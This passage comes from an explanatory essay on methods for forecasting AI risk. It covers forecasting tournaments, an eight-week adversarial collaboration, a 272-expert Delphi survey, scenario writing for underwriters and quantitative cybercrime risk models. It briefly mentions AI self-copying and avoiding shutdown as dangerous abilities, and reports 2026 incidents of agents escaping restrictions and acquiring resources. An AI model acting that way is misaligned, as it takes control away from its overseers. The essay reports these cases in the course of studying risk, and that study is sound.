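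Both formats can mislead. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny may still type 1 into a box marked "%", while examples of very rare events encourage people to give very small numbers. A campaigner could make the public look alarmed or calm by choosing between the two formats. The versions differed in both the examples and the units, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more. But the comparison does show that many people had no settled number in mind, so a single survey of the public is weak evidence of what people believe and even weaker evidence of the actual risk.

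### Who was right about AI progress?

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
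| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters', and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect language models improving faster than people expected. Counting them as one piece of evidence reduces the ratio to between 2 and 4.

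Specialists may also expect too much from technology in general. In the same tournament, they overestimated progress in climate technology more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The climate and AI experts were different people, but specialists who tend to expect rapid progress in their own field would have done better on the AI questions and worse on the hydrogen one.

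Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical forecaster did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. This supports the earlier point that a crude method can be hard to beat when data are scarce. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation.

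The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. It therefore doesn't follow from the superforecasters' mistakes about AI that the worried experts are right about extinction, or from the superforecasters' record on politics and economics that AI is safe.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The result will be another test of forecasts about AI's abilities, but will again provide little evidence about whether people can control AI.

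### Eight weeks of disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more intensive study, in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

In an adversarial collaboration like this one, people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The participants defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's population stays below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The table gives median answers.

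| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI thinks better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
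| AI causes extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group and the sceptics changed their odds by similar factors, although in percentage points the concerned group seems to have moved 250 times as far. The concerned group multiplied its odds by 0.75 and the sceptics multiplied theirs by about 1.2, so both acted as if they had received only weak evidence. Some of that evidence came from outside the project. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

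The sceptics already thought AI was 90% likely to become very capable by 2100, so the disagreement wasn't mainly about that. If a catastrophe requires such AI, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.12% to only about 0.13%, unless earlier arrival also made it more dangerous. They expected societies to change slowly and thought it would remain difficult to kill everyone. Many of them still considered their own estimates worryingly high.

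### The best question they could find

Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer should reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

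The institute gives an example of how much a question like this can matter to one person. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some result that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the result doesn't occur, their estimate should rise to 29.7%, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Someone who reasons consistently can't expect their estimate to move in a particular direction. We can therefore expect a question to bring two people's estimates closer together only if they predict different answers, because then at least one of them will probably be surprised. Even a question as useful as the one in the example would be only 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens.

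The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect them more than theory. The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents escaped restrictions and acquired resources, resemble what they had in mind. The institute could ask the same 22 people again to find out whether the sceptics changed their minds as much as they had said they would.

### Who trusts long arguments?

The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help forecast the future. This is one of the few direct observations of how each side treats arguments with little evidence.

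It could mean that the concerned group trusted those arguments too much or that the sceptics trusted them too little. People may also trust an argument more because they already accept its conclusion. The sceptics also relied on theory. They started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

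The institute chose participants because they disagreed, which limits what can be inferred from the results. If 1,000 people heard both sides and 900 settled on estimates between 1% and 10%, an organiser who wanted strong disagreement would recruit from the other 100 and find that arguments hardly moved them. People who are easy to persuade may have left both extremes before the study began.

Selection also makes it hard to explain differences between the groups. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters, who had practised estimating from past frequencies. The concerned participants were referred by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by effective altruists. Their trust in long arguments might come from their training, friends or personalities rather than from anything specific to AI. The groups may also have moved slightly towards each other without persuasion, since people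 chosen for extreme answers often give less extreme ones when asked again.

A better study would recruit people without asking their opinion of AI, measure how much they trust multi-step arguments on several subjects, and score their forecasts. The institute suggests checking whether such trust is related to accuracy. Until someone does, the finding shows that these two groups differ but not which one was mistaken.

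Averaging their answers wouldn't settle the matter either. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric average of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives 1.7%. The choice of formula changes the result sixfold, and hardly anyone in either group believed anything close to these numbers.

### Twenty-four chances of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports more alarming estimates by a much larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, surveyed between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how much harm AI would do by late 2030 in 24 areas, such as cyberattacks, false information and unemployment.

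In 18 of the 24 areas, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Even if they took practical, cost-effective precautions, the average was still at least 5% in every area.

If the 24 areas were independent, with a probability of 10% for 18 of them and 5% for the other six, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

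1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 0.89

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they didn't ask for the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. But correlation alone doesn't make the numbers modest, because it doesn't change the expected number of areas with a catastrophe, which is at least 18 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.05, or 2.1. The chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, but then futures with any catastrophe would have to average catastrophes in about ten areas. If they averaged five areas, the chance would be 42%.

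The areas overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that a bioweapon made with AI's help plausibly belongs in more than one category. If companies had raced to release that AI, experts could count the result under competitive dynamics, weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure. Adding up the categories can therefore count one disaster several times.

Splitting the danger into 24 descriptions may also have raised the estimates, as it did in the unpacking experiments. Most experts rated only the areas they knew about, so few had to consider what their estimates implied when combined. The researchers could test this by asking a second, randomly chosen group of experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030. If that group said 20% and the estimates for separate areas implied 60%, at least one set of answers would be wrong.

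The answer format may have affected the answers too. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea could spread the points evenly and give catastrophe 20%. The study also reports averages, which a few worried experts can raise considerably. If eight experts say 2% and two say 45%, the average is 10.6%, but the median is 2%.

Although 272 experts took part, only 34 to 163 of them rated each area. Of the 826 people the researchers invited through channels they could track, 20% completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that expertise in AI risk isn't the same as skill at forecasting.

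### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of a catastrophe matters even more. The Delphi study counted over a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also financial losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

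People can easily mistake this for a forecast of mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions". An expert who expected an enormously expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could have contributed to that number. If readers then worry more about dying, part of the increase comes from a changed definition rather than from evidence.

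Another panel shows how much estimates can differ when the threshold changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| What counts | By when | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone (Delphi) | 2030 | 21.5% |
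| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion (institute's panel) | 2050 | 62% |
| AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years, if progress is rapid (institute's panel) | 2030 | 1% |
| The same, if progress is slow (institute's panel) | 2030 | 0.08% |

The institute's experts also gave a 25% chance that an event of the kind in the second row would happen by 2031. That figure seems to assume that such an event happens by 2050, in which case the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%. Both figures are far below 89%, even though killing 50 people is a much lower bar than killing a million. The comparison isn't exact, because the Delphi study also included slow and intangible harms and reported means instead of medians. But the gap is another reason not to treat the 24 areas as independent.

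Superforecasters were sometimes more worried than experts. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, while experts gave 62% and the public gave 35%. People who are sceptical about extinction can still expect serious accidents, so a question about "AI risk" that doesn't specify the harm mixes two different opinions.

The Delphi study's more hopeful results need the same scrutiny. Experts thought practical precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%. But the survey described those precautions in a single sentence and left each expert to imagine the policies. The result is evidence that experts think precautions would help, but it doesn't show that any particular law would nearly halve the risk.

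### One group for stories, another for probabilities

A panel can estimate only the dangers that somebody has thought to ask about. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose adding a group that writes detailed stories of how AI could cause enormous harm. Insurance underwriters would independently estimate the probability and cost of each, decision-makers would combine the results, and everyone would repeat the process as they learned more.

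The idea comes partly from American terrorism insurance. Insurers have had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, because insurers need these details to work out which buildings would be contaminated.

Those details make the cost easier to estimate but the exact event less likely, since a real bomb could go off on another corner or a calmer day. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate only losses, so this causes no problem. Under the new proposal, underwriters would also estimate probabilities, and they would have to treat each story as one example of a wider class of attacks or accidents.

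Carpenter and colleagues describe the total cost with a standard insurance model. Catastrophes happen at random times, and each causes a random loss. In its simplest form,

expected yearly loss = expected catastrophes per year × average loss per catastrophe

If a catastrophe happens about once every 50 years and costs $200 billion on average, the expected loss is $4 billion a year. This figure is too low if it leaves out a type of catastrophe that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones the Lucretius problem. They divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. The storytellers' task is to make the last group smaller.

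Having one person write a scenario and another estimate its probability is a sensible precaution. A writer who has spent months making a story coherent is likely to find it convincing, and may choose details to justify a probability they already had in mind. Separating the jobs also guards against complacency, because an underwriter who thinks a disaster is unlikely can't stop someone else from describing it.

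But underwriters still have to read the stories. The scenario about Poland affected the Istanbul forecasters' estimates even though they hadn't written it. One way to check for this effect would be to give some underwriters the full story and others a short list of the events that matter, then compare their probabilities. The difference would show how much the storytelling affected them. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically how their process could improve on relying only on past events, but they haven't shown that underwriters who read stories about AI give accurate probabilities.

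The storytellers should also describe successes, so that the underwriters don't hear only one side.

### Turning scenarios into risk models

Other researchers break a scenario into quantities that they can estimate separately. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that estimates without scenarios leave out important dangers, while scenarios without estimates don't help people weigh risks against benefits. Their colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, explain how to combine the two. In Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the main example is cybercrime, and the model multiplies four things:

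yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage. Researchers first estimate these numbers for criminals who don't use AI, then ask experts how an AI with certain test scores would change the estimates.

Suppose 100 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected annual damage is $40 million. If AI lets each group make six attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $96 million. Together, these two modest-looking changes multiply the damage by 2.4. Laying out the estimate this way also lets critics identify which number they dispute.

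Experts give a range for each quantity, following the IDEA protocol. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the total damage. This range represents the uncertainty better than a single number, but it will be too narrow if the experts' ranges are too narrow, and it may be wrong if the model treats related quantities as independent. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on AI often neglects the relationships between quantities.

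Murray and colleagues also use language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. This makes it easier to update hundreds of estimates whenever a new AI comes out. But ten runs of the same model aren't ten independent estimates. If 80% of the variance in the model's errors is common to every run, averaging ten runs reduces the variance by only 18%, compared with 90% for ten independent experts. Agreement with human experts doesn't prove that the model is accurate either, because it may have learned their mistakes from the same books and articles.

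Cybercrime forecasts are relatively easy to check because new data come out every year. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, so their forecasts can soon be compared with the actual losses. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control as well, but there are no yearly figures for that.

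*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and concludes that there is still no agreement on the best methods. Engineers who estimated the risk of nuclear accidents in 1975 could list a reactor's parts and work out how failures might combine, but nobody has a comparable list for an AI that people can use for almost anything. European rules nevertheless call for developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining them, so a company could satisfy a regulator with a precise-looking number based on very little evidence.

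### Comparing the three methods

Narratives such as "AI 2027", argument maps and expert elicitation make different kinds of mistake easy to find.

| | What it exposes | What it can hide | What anyone can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative scenario | Missing steps, odd timing and practical problems | Other routes, and which details the ending depends on | Dated predictions, such as revenue or test scores |
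| Argument map | Unstated premises and the exact point of disagreement | Links between premises, and routes nobody has drawn | Whether probabilities are consistent, and any premise about the near future |
| Structured elicitation | How much experts disagree, and whether discussion changes their minds | Shared sources, vague definitions and who declined to take part | Accuracy and calibration on questions with known answers |

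Of the three methods, elicitation has the best record on questions that eventually get answered. It is also the easiest to misuse on questions that don't, because readers can mistake a number from 272 experts for a measurement. They are less likely to make that mistake with a vivid story, and a map shows them which premise a number belongs to. The Delphi study would be much harder to misread if it gave the chain of events the experts had in mind for each percentage.

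The methods can also correct one another. Writers could produce several stories, only some ending in disaster, and an analyst could map the premises each ending depends on. One panel could then estimate those premises, while another estimated the overall chance of catastrophe without seeing the stories or the map. If the two answers differed greatly, the organisers would know that the descriptions were affecting people's judgment, but not which answer was closer to the truth.
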